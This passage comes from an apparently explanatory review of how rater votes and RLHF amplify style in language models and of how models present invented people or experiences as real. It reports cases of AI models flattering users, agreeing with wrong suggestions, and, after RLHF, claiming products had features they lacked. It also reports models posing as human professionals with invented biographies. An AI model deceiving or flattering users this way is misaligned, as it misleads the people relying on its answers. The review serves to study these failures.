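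Flattery still helped answers win votes after Prolific adjusted for each model's overall quality, and it had almost no correlation with whether the answer achieved the user's goal. The adjusted effect is small, but a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn the larger, unadjusted effect. Prolific attributes most of the difference between the two effects to weak models that happen to flatter. That explanation is puzzling, because weak models would lose more often, which would make the pooled effect smaller than the adjusted one.

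Longer answers did better on Chatbot Arena but slightly worse in this study. People who hold a whole conversation with each model may get tired of long answers, and models had also changed in the two years between the studies. Voters' preference for longer answers may depend on how long the answers already are.

The results most relevant to vividness are those on engagement. An answer that was one standard deviation more engaging had a 57 per cent chance of winning, or 55 per cent after Prolific accounted for how well it achieved the user's goal. Reasoning models got top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking, because people found them careful and clinical. Participants described some winning models as "more like a person", and one reported being moved to tears. An answer that expressed an appropriate degree of doubt had a 48 per cent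 chance of winning.

These preferences may matter more as models improve. Between mid-2025 and 2026, the share of contests decided by flattery or length rose from 6.6 per cent towards 9 per cent. Prolific thinks this is because models have become more similar in substance, so more contests are decided on style. If two models both explain scattering correctly, the answer with the fishing boat might win more often than it did when one model usually got the physics wrong.

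### The reasons raters give

Researchers can also ask people why they voted as they did. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared answers to over 40,000 prompts and explained each choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues counted how many explanations contained words associated with various qualities.

| Quality | Share of explanations that mention it |
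|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% |
| Length or detail | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 9.2% |

For questions about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 62.4 per cent of explanations mentioned correctness. But the word list for correctness includes "complete", "informative" and "understanding", so an explanation that called a false story informative would count as mentioning correctness. There was no list for stories, warmth or emotion, so calling an answer "touching" would not be counted.

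The raters may also have been repeating their instructions. Wang and colleagues told them to put correctness and completeness ahead of clarity, and clarity ahead of length. Within correctness, following the user's instructions came before factual accuracy. In the guidelines' example, an answer that names the right winner of the 2024 European football championship but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names the wrong winner but gets the date and city right. These rules don't mention storytelling, so a rater who chose an answer for its story would have had to give a different reason.

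The raters worked under better conditions than most. Wang and colleagues encouraged them to check facts online and had at least three people rate each comparison. They also removed comparisons on which raters disagreed strongly, because these might be too subjective. This makes the data more consistent, but it could have removed some pairs in which raters disagreed over a good story.

People's explanations of their choices are partly informative. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations from Community Alignment with the differences their method had found in the same pairs. About 60 per cent of the explanations matched one of the four differences present in the pair, while 33 per cent matched one of four differences that were absent. Prolific instead asked a language model to explain people's votes. The explanations sounded convincing, but when Prolific turned them into features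 and scored new conversations without revealing the winner, its predictions got 1.4 points worse.

In *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured which properties of an answer went with winning votes, rather than relying on explanations. They used two sets of votes, one on academic advice from Reddit and one on answers to general questions. Addressing the main question ranked first in both. The share of misleading claims ranked low in both, but this doesn't show that voters ignored false claims, because the scores run from positive to negative and a property that voters disliked would also rank low.

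### Whether a vote for vividness is a mistake

Raters may have good reason to like examples, because an example can make an answer better. Someone who doesn't understand compound interest may learn more from seeing how £100 grows over ten years than from the formula. Friendliness can also matter as much as information to someone who has just had bad news from a doctor.

The data support this objection up to a point. In Prolific's results, more engaging answers did better even among answers that achieved the user's goal equally well, which suggests that people valued engagement separately. Li and colleagues warn that longer answers can be better, for example when they work through their reasoning, so a statistical correction for length may remove some of the credit for real quality. In Findeis and colleagues' data, answers with more examples also tended to be the ones Gemini rated as more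 correct.

The objection is weaker for confidence, which helps a reader only if it is warranted. Voters on Chatbot Arena favoured confident answers and disliked admissions of uncertainty, and Prolific found a small penalty for appropriate doubt. Some of the dislike of hedging may still be fair, because hedging can be a way to avoid a question. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often, but Movva and colleagues' method does not separate the two.

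One way to tell a merit from a bias is to ask whether the rater would still choose the answer after learning everything about it. A parent who votes for the story of Ines because a six-year-old would enjoy it has a good reason, and would probably keep it after learning that Ines doesn't exist. But the parent might change their vote after learning that the sky is not a reflection of the sea. If so, the original vote rewarded both a real merit and an error the parent hadn't noticed.

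An experiment could separate the effect of a story from the effect of accuracy. Researchers would write four versions of each answer, with or without a story and with correct or incorrect facts, and show raters random pairs of them. Comparing the two correct versions would show how much raters like the story, and comparing the incorrect version with a story to the correct version without one would show whether they like it enough to outweigh the error. Telling half of the raters about the error would show how much of the result came from not noticing it. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would be a start, but votes on whatever answers two models happened to write can't replace a trial of stories.

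## How training amplifies what raters reward

Most preferences that researchers have found in votes are slight. On Chatbot Arena, for example, voters chose the more emotional of two answers 58 per cent of the time. A model that only copied this preference would become a little more emotional, but RLHF makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, so it can turn a slight preference among raters into a habit in the model.

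### From a close vote to a habit

Ideal training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward / β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Here β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The formula has an exponential because the penalty depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become. At the best balance between reward and penalty, β times that logarithm equals the answer's reward plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Dividing by β and undoing the logarithm gives the formula.

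When two answers compete, the rescaling cancels out, and training multiplies the odds between them by e^(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. In the Bradley-Terry formula, e^gap is also the odds in the raters' vote. So training in effect raises the odds in the vote to the power 1/β:

new odds = starting odds × (vote odds)^(1/β)

Suppose a model tells a story in 10 per cent of its answers, and every story scores 0.10 points more than every plain answer. That gap corresponds to a vote of about 53 to 47, or odds of 1.105. If β is 0.05, the power is 20, and 1.105 to the power of 20 is about 7.4. The odds of a story rise from 0.11 to 0.82, so the model now tells one in about 45 per cent of its answers. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real model. The result depends heavily on β:

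| β | Answers with a story before training | Answers with a story after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 94% |

The reward model learned the same gap of 0.10 in the earlier example, where most raters missed the error in a vivid but false answer. If the starting model gave that answer 10 per cent of the time, training with β = 0.05 would raise the figure to about 45 per cent, even though every rater in the example cared more about accuracy than vividness.

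Training amplifies a preference for accuracy in the same way. If an error lowers an answer's overall reward by 0.5 points, the same training divides the false answer's odds by about 22,000. Amplification therefore favours stories over facts only where the vivid but less accurate answer gets the higher reward.

In practice, developers may stop training before they reach the ideal policy, and some stories will score worse than a plain answer. A value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

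### Preferences that reward models exaggerate

The example assumes that the reward model learns raters' preferences exactly. It may instead exaggerate them, or reward something that raters don't like.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than using the original, because rewriting can change other things too. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models.

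On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was over 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. General-purpose models used as judges chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' biases in 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. When only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, nearly as close as the vote in the example. Yet the reward models favoured jargon much more than the people who judged the test pairs did. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

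These results fit the idea that reward models turn small imbalances in their data into larger preferences, but they don't prove it. The people who judged the test pairs had not rated the training data, and they may have noticed jargon more because the answers differed in little else.

None of the five features is storytelling, and two of the biases would probably work against it, because a reward model that favours lists and vague claims would give lower scores to narrative prose and the concrete detail that makes it vivid. But the vagueness test used questions about research on language processing, so its result may not apply to an explanation for a child.

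*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a cruder example of the same process in a small reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, the model scored "I don't know" below both the right answer and a joke about the user's mother. It also penalised web links. A reader who searched the training data found 230 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained "I don't know" and 165 in which only the preferred answer did. For web links, the counts were 940 and 199.

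A penalty for links matters because links can show where an answer's facts come from. However, the reward model was weak, and the test links were fake. The study also found signs that famous names affected the reward, but could not confirm this by changing the text.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases by adding new comparisons to the training data. They started with pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias and had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected answer to include it. The reward model then trains on many examples in which, for instance, plain language is preferred to jargon, which offsets the bias in the original data.

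This reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The effect varied widely by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for agreement with the user. The reward models had favoured these last two features no more than people did, so the new pairs made them favour the features too little.

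A developer could make similar pairs for stories by adding an invented anecdote to rejected answers. If the reward model already scored anecdotes about as highly as people do, training on these pairs might make it penalise true and useful ones too, so the developer would need to measure the bias first.

### What voting data adds to a reward model

Training on votes can also weaken the reward for style. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One was trained on three datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in HH-RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training was meant to encourage, and for 17 other features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression estimated how many points of reward each feature added, holding the others constant.

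Adding the human votes in HH-RLHF to a reward model's training data raised its reward for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered its reward for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Eloquence isn't the same as vividness, but in this case training on more human votes reduced the extra points for well-written answers without eliminating them.

The second reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26 per cent of pairs, about as often as InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another. In 73 per cent of pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either answer, so many of the votes may have been close to arbitrary.

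Revel and colleagues also had a model rewrite a random 1 per cent of the data in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human votes fell from 74 to 71 per cent. The only significant cause they found was a change in how positive an answer sounded. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by about 13 per cent when the preferred answer became less positive, and by about 12 per cent when the rejected one became more positive. So tone alone could change the reward, but the effect was small.

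### Biases that remain in newer reward models

Revel and colleagues studied old, small models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older OpenAssistant model and four newer models, including the top-ranked model on a widely used benchmark.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer. The older model was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

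The results on confidence are more relevant to stories. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher. Ines's grandfather has no doubts about the sky, so these reward models might score his explanation above a correct but hedged one. They would presumably score a confident textbook explanation just as highly.

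The reward models also still favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. The old model did worst, but a newer one was nearly as bad, at 58 per cent.

Some of these biases have a fairly simple fix. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, took the average difference, and removed that component before the model produced its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging, and a similar method reduced length biases. Combining the corrections lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

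The method didn't work for agreement with the user. Removing that component also made the models less willing to accept correct suggestions. The method also seemed unsuitable for a weaker bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. A preference for stories might be similarly hard to remove, because turning an explanation into a story changes its content as well as its wording. Fein and colleagues didn't test this, or how much language models pick up the biases of the reward models used to train them.

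### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a reward for style changed how a language model wrote. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overly familiar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the model's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

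The numbers didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when references to these creatures rose further. Many appeared in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Under its instructions, the model had to be enthusiastic about truth and science, but also "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were nearly 80 times as common per answer with the personality as without it.

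The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was increasing it. The company compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with those words. The percentage doesn't measure how much higher the reward was.

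OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins increased in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit also spread through a feedback loop. Rewarded answers contained goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Developers later trained the model to imitate some of its own answers, which made it even more likely to mention goblins. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

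OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

A real model uses the same network for every prompt, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in another. The formula for the ideal policy does not account for this spread because it treats each prompt separately, so a reward for goblins in Nerdy answers has no effect on any other answer. With a real model, a developer who rewards lively characters in bedtime stories might find more of them in answers to factual questions, even if the reward model scores both kinds of answer correctly.

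The case is good evidence that training can reward figurative language and spread it. OpenAI could also trace the habit to a specific reward, which Raiyan could not do when comparing Llama 3 before and after tuning. But OpenAI's account doesn't trace that reward to human raters, and it might have come from an AI judge following a description of the personality. A metaphor also isn't a false claim. Users who read that a little goblin is hiding in their code know it isn't there, but they may well believe that Ines exists.

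### Emotional tone in two released models

Two cases from 2025 are more closely connected to human approval. Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick that April, but it had entered a different version on Chatbot Arena. The site's operators later described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

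Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts, again using Gemini to label the answers' traits. Here, a trait's strength is the share of answer pairs in which the Arena version showed more of it, minus the share in which it showed less.

| Trait | Strength in the Arena version, compared with the public one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
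| Compliments the user more | 0.92 |
| Expresses more emotion | 0.87 |
| More empathetic to the user | 0.84 |
| More formal | −0.37 |

The Arena version of Meta's model was the more emotional one in at least 87 per cent of pairs. In Chatbot Arena votes from the previous summer, emotion had a strength of only 0.02. If Meta trained the model on votes like those, this would be a striking example of amplification. But the published comparisons don't show how Meta customised the model, and Meta could simply have asked for a chattier tone.

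The style seems to have won some votes. The news site The Decoder reported that the Arena version fell from second to fifth place when the ranking adjusted for length and formatting. In Arena's published analysis of tone, it also lost places after adjustments for tone, emojis, length and formatting together. That doesn't show how much emotion alone contributed, since the Arena version was also longer in almost every pair. Findeis and colleagues didn't measure whether the Arena version told more stories.

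Later that month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably worsened the problem, because they can favour agreeable answers.

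The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. A model trained to please can therefore become more emotional without becoming more cheerful, because it may echo a user's anger. Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, generally prefer a positive tone.

OpenAI's tests before the release failed to stop it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions. It had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Asking people whether they preferred the new model or the old one could not reveal a problem that they liked, at least in the short term.

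Of these cases, this one most clearly links human approval to emotional tone. Still, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once. A thumbs-up also differs from a rater's vote, because the user sees one answer and often has a personal stake in it. OpenAI's account covers flattery and emotional validation, not stories or false facts.

### Poor judges of stories

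If reward models had learned to strongly favour stories, they might be expected to score good stories above weaker ones. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,133 story prompts, each with four stories. The reward model had to give its highest score to the story that people preferred, which random guessing would achieve 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Correct choices |
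|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen, trained on story preferences | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, acting as a judge | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge | 56.8% |
| ArmoRM, the best general reward model | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 32.7% |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 14.9% |

The best existing model, at 66.3 per cent, was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not trained to produce rewards. Several reward models did worse than chance. The existing models also did worse when the preferred story was written by a human and its rivals by AI models. Xia and colleagues' own reward model did much better after training on about 100,000 pairs of stories, so reward models can learn people's taste in stories from suitable data.

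This counts against the idea that general preference training makes reward models good at judging stories. It is weaker evidence against a crude preference for stories over plain explanations, because every option in the test was a story. A reward model could score any story above any plain explanation and still fail to pick the best of four stories.

A reward model that judges stories poorly might encourage bad ones. ArmoRM chose correctly 56.4 per cent of the time when the stories differed mainly in fluency, but only 44.2 per cent of the time when they differed mainly in characterisation. Training with such a model might reward smooth prose more reliably than believable characters.

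The benchmark's labels also depend partly on AI. For most prompts, four language models ranked the AI-written stories and people then checked the result. People did the ranking only when the models' rankings differed sharply. A low score may therefore reflect disagreement with other models' rankings as well as with people's preferences.

### Models that became terser

Findeis and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and found no general trend toward longer, warmer and more expressive responses. If training steadily amplified everything raters like, successive models should show such a trend. A positive number in this table means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o.

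| Model | More verbose | More examples | More enthusiastic | More emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Voters in all three preference datasets that Findeis and colleagues studied favoured longer answers with more examples, but GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat were much terser than GPT-4o and gave fewer examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wordier than GPT-4o, but it was less enthusiastic than Gemini 2.5 Pro and complimented users far less often. Developers can evidently reverse a habit that raters reward, or at least choose not to amplify it. Raters' tastes may also have changed, since people in Prolific's more recent study slightly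 preferred shorter answers.

Emotion barely changed in any of the models, though the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested that Gemini's labels may miss some of the difference. Measuring broad traits can also miss specific habits. GPT-5.1-Chat was terser and less enthusiastic than GPT-4o, but OpenAI first clearly noticed the goblins after GPT-5.1 launched. A model could similarly write shorter, calmer answers and still include an invented grandfather in more of them.

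## Invented cases presented as real

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether afternoon coffee is bad for sleep. The answer could include a made-up case in any of these forms:

| Kind | Example | Does it deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hypothetical | "Imagine a nurse who drinks coffee at four and is still awake at one." | No |
| Composite | "Dana's story combines those of several patients at a sleep clinic." | Only if there were no such patients, or the answer hides the blending |
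| Unlabelled invented person | "Dana, a nurse in Leeds, gave up afternoon coffee and was sleeping through within a week." | Yes |
| False first-person experience | "I used to lie awake for hours until I stopped drinking coffee after lunch." | Yes, if the user believes it |
| Invented source | "Harlow and Pike (2019) found that afternoon coffee costs people 40 minutes of sleep." | Yes |

The advice in every row could be sound, but the invented Dana misrepresents the evidence for it. A reader who believes she is real counts her as one person who slept better after giving up afternoon coffee, when no such person exists. The word "imagine" makes it clear that the imaginary nurse only illustrates the advice. Green and Brock's experiments suggest that labeling a case as invented may not make it less persuasive, but the label lets readers decide how much the case should count.

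Composite cases are harder to judge. A doctor can blend several real patients' cases to protect their privacy, and say so, but a chatbot has no patients, so a case it labels a composite may still be entirely invented.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) groups invented people, events, quotations and court cases as one class of error, but some are much easier to detect than others. A reader can search for an invented study, such as Harlow and Pike's, and find that it doesn't exist, but can't rule out a nurse called Dana in Leeds this way. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) treats citing invented studies in a scientific paper as equivalent to falsification, a recognised form of misconduct.

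Developers' written rules also separate fiction from deception. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) states that a model should basically never lie, even to be kind. This rule covers only statements put forward as true, so a role-play or persuasive essay that the user requested doesn't count as lying. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets a default that models should not mislead users. Users can waive this default, but a company that builds a product on the model can't waive it for them. Both documents would allow Ines and her grandfather in a bedtime story, but not in a factual answer that presents them as real people.

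### How votes could favour invention

Raters' votes could train a model to break these rules. Specific details make a case more believable, and a rater can't look up a private person, so the rater may reward an invented case for being vivid without noticing the deception.

In the classic study on detail, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Participants judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. According to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Each added detail is one more thing that could be false. If an anecdote has five independent details, each with a 90 per cent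 chance of being true, there is a 59 per cent chance that all five are true.

Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another experiment avoided this problem by giving two groups of forecasters different statements. The first group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The second estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second's was 0.47 per cent. As *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody in the first group could have read their statement as "suspension but no invasion", because it didn't mention an invasion. The invasion probably made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

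Raters may be less prone to this mistake. Charness and colleagues found that fewer people made it when they could earn a little money for a correct answer, and fewer still when they could talk it over with others. Raters also choose between answers instead of estimating probabilities. Trusting a person's detailed account is often reasonable, because someone who was on the boat can describe it more easily than someone who wasn't. But a language model can produce convincing details as easily for an invented trip as for a real one.

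The claim that private anecdotes are hard to check has stronger support. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined 366 short first-person entries about her own life that OpenAI's models had written for a gift book. An AI auditor compared the main scene in each entry with an archive that included two memoirs and 353,000 words of her writing and talks. Renze settled a few points herself.

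| Result of the audit | Entries |
|---|---|
| The archive confirmed the scene | 12 |
| The setting or people were real, but the scene appeared invented | 227 |
| Nothing in the archive related to the scene | 108 |
| The archive contradicted the entry | 19 |

Even with so much material about one person, the audit could show only 5 per cent of the entries to be false. Some of the unconfirmed scenes may have happened without anyone recording them. The labels are also uncertain, because other AI raters often disagreed about which category an unconfirmed scene belonged in. They did agree that very few scenes could be confirmed. A rater with a few minutes and a search engine would have little chance of checking a story about a nurse in Leeds.

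However, if raters can't tell an invented case from a real one, they should like both equally. Under the formula for ideal training, two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other, so training would make real and invented cases more common in the same proportion. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers contain an anecdote, and nine out of ten of those anecdotes are invented. If training raised that share to 50 per cent, nine out of ten anecdotes would still be invented, but users would see five times as many invented ones.

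If raters like anecdotes, invented ones can spread even if raters don't prefer invention, because a model can make up a suitable anecdote for any question but may know few real ones. But the evidence that raters like anecdotes is thin and comes mainly from Reddit. Some raters might also mark down a chatbot that claims to have had a human experience, such as lying awake at night.

### Unsupported claims before and after RLHF

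The closest experiment on training is *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In the main test, a model acted as a shop assistant for a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as a television with an OLED screen. The model had a list of the features of three products, but the customer could see only their prices. Liang and colleagues varied what the list showed about the cheapest product, then counted how often the model claimed that it had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

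| What the model's list showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed similarly. Confusion about the products did not seem to explain the change in either model. Liang and colleagues estimated what each model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and compared these probabilities with its claims to the customer. Their Bullshit Index is one minus the absolute correlation between the two. It is near 1 when the claims are only weakly correlated with the probabilities, and it rose by about 0.29 after RLHF.

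An AI judge also looked for four misleading habits. Empty rhetoric is flowery language with no substance, and paltering is the use of true statements to mislead. Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, while unverified claims are confident statements without support. All four became more common in the shopping test, in a set of conversations with 100 kinds of AI assistant, and in a set of political questions. The table shows the increases, apparently in percentage points:

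| Habit | Shopping | 100 kinds of assistant | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The increases were much smaller outside the shop. The categories are also subjective. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label examples, agreement was very low, at 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority's label 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

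A larger limitation is that the training used no human ratings. The models came from the same group's earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a judge rewards pleasing claims it can't check, but it doesn't show how often human raters do so.

*RLHS* also supports the idea that hiding the fault matters. When the simulated customer gave feedback right after the conversation, training made the models' advice worse for customers. When the customer first learned whether the product met its needs, training made the advice better. A buyer will eventually see that a television lacks a feature, but someone who follows Dana's example won't find out that she doesn't exist.

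*Machine Bullshit* does not count anecdotes separately, but two of its sample answers come close to invented cases. OpenAI's o3-mini, playing a health consultant, wrote that a supplement had already helped many users, although its instructions mentioned no users and described the product as not fully tested. Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing a dating coach, claimed to have learned from "observing countless online dating profiles". Both models had instructions to recommend or offer something, and neither example compares a model before and after training.

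### Counts of invented people and experiences

No published study seems to have counted invented people or anecdotes in a model's factual answers before and after preference training. Existing counts mostly come from finished models writing fiction or playing assigned roles.

Models' false claims of personal experience have received the most attention. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) held 960 simulated conversations with each of four models. Many opening questions invited humanlike answers, for example by asking what the model had enjoyed as a child. In one sample reply, a model tells a user who gets anxious at parties that it finds deep breaths helpful and sometimes steps outside for a few minutes. Claims to have a past were less common than validating the user's feelings and using words such as "I",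 which were the most common humanlike behaviours.

Assigned roles have a large effect. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 models how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three related questions. Without a professional role, they acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8 per cent of answers. With one, they did so in 36.2 per cent:

| Role | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
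|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

One model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Diep had started this biography by instructing the model that it had 25 years of experience, and the model mostly filled in the rest. The other 76 per cent of the neurosurgeon's answers did not mention AI, but an answer can leave that out without inventing a biography.

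In a separate experiment, Diep added instructions to the neurosurgeon role. Telling models to put honesty first raised the share of answers that acknowledged being AI only from 22.7 to 26.2 per cent. Telling them to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised it to 66.6 per cent. A general rule against deception may therefore do little to reduce invented cases unless developers also state that it covers them.

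Training may already have reduced false claims to be human. In *RealityTest* (2026), GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI in response to 13 per cent of direct queries, while the newer GPT-5.1 did so for 86 per cent. The gap suggests that OpenAI trained the two models differently, but it doesn't show how. A model that readily admits to being an AI could still present an invented case, such as Dana's, as real.

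Fiction written by models gives a clue about how training could affect the people they invent. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories from simple requests such as "Write a story". Elias appeared in 26.5 per cent of the stories, Mara in 16.7 per cent and Elara in 13.1 per cent. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 favourite words.

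One of the four models was OLMo 3, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. They searched the stories used in each stage of training after the model had learned to predict text:

| Stage | Stories | Share with a favourite word |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

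The words were more common in the later stages, but still far rarer than in the models' own stories. This fits the idea that preference training can turn an occasional choice into a frequent one, but the evidence is indirect. Hamilton and Mimno counted the words only in the preferred answer of each pair. If the rejected answers mentioned Elias just as often, training on the pairs would not have rewarded using the name. They also didn't compare stories that OLMo 3 wrote before and after each stage.

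These stories deceive nobody, since the user asked for fiction. But the models' favourite names could help researchers find invented people in factual answers. If Elara kept turning up there as a patient or a satisfied customer, she would probably be made up. The method might stop working if developers tried to suppress the names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested lists of banned names as part of a study of 20 models. Other names became the new favourites, and the share of names found in official name records fell by more than half.

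### Other reasons why models invent

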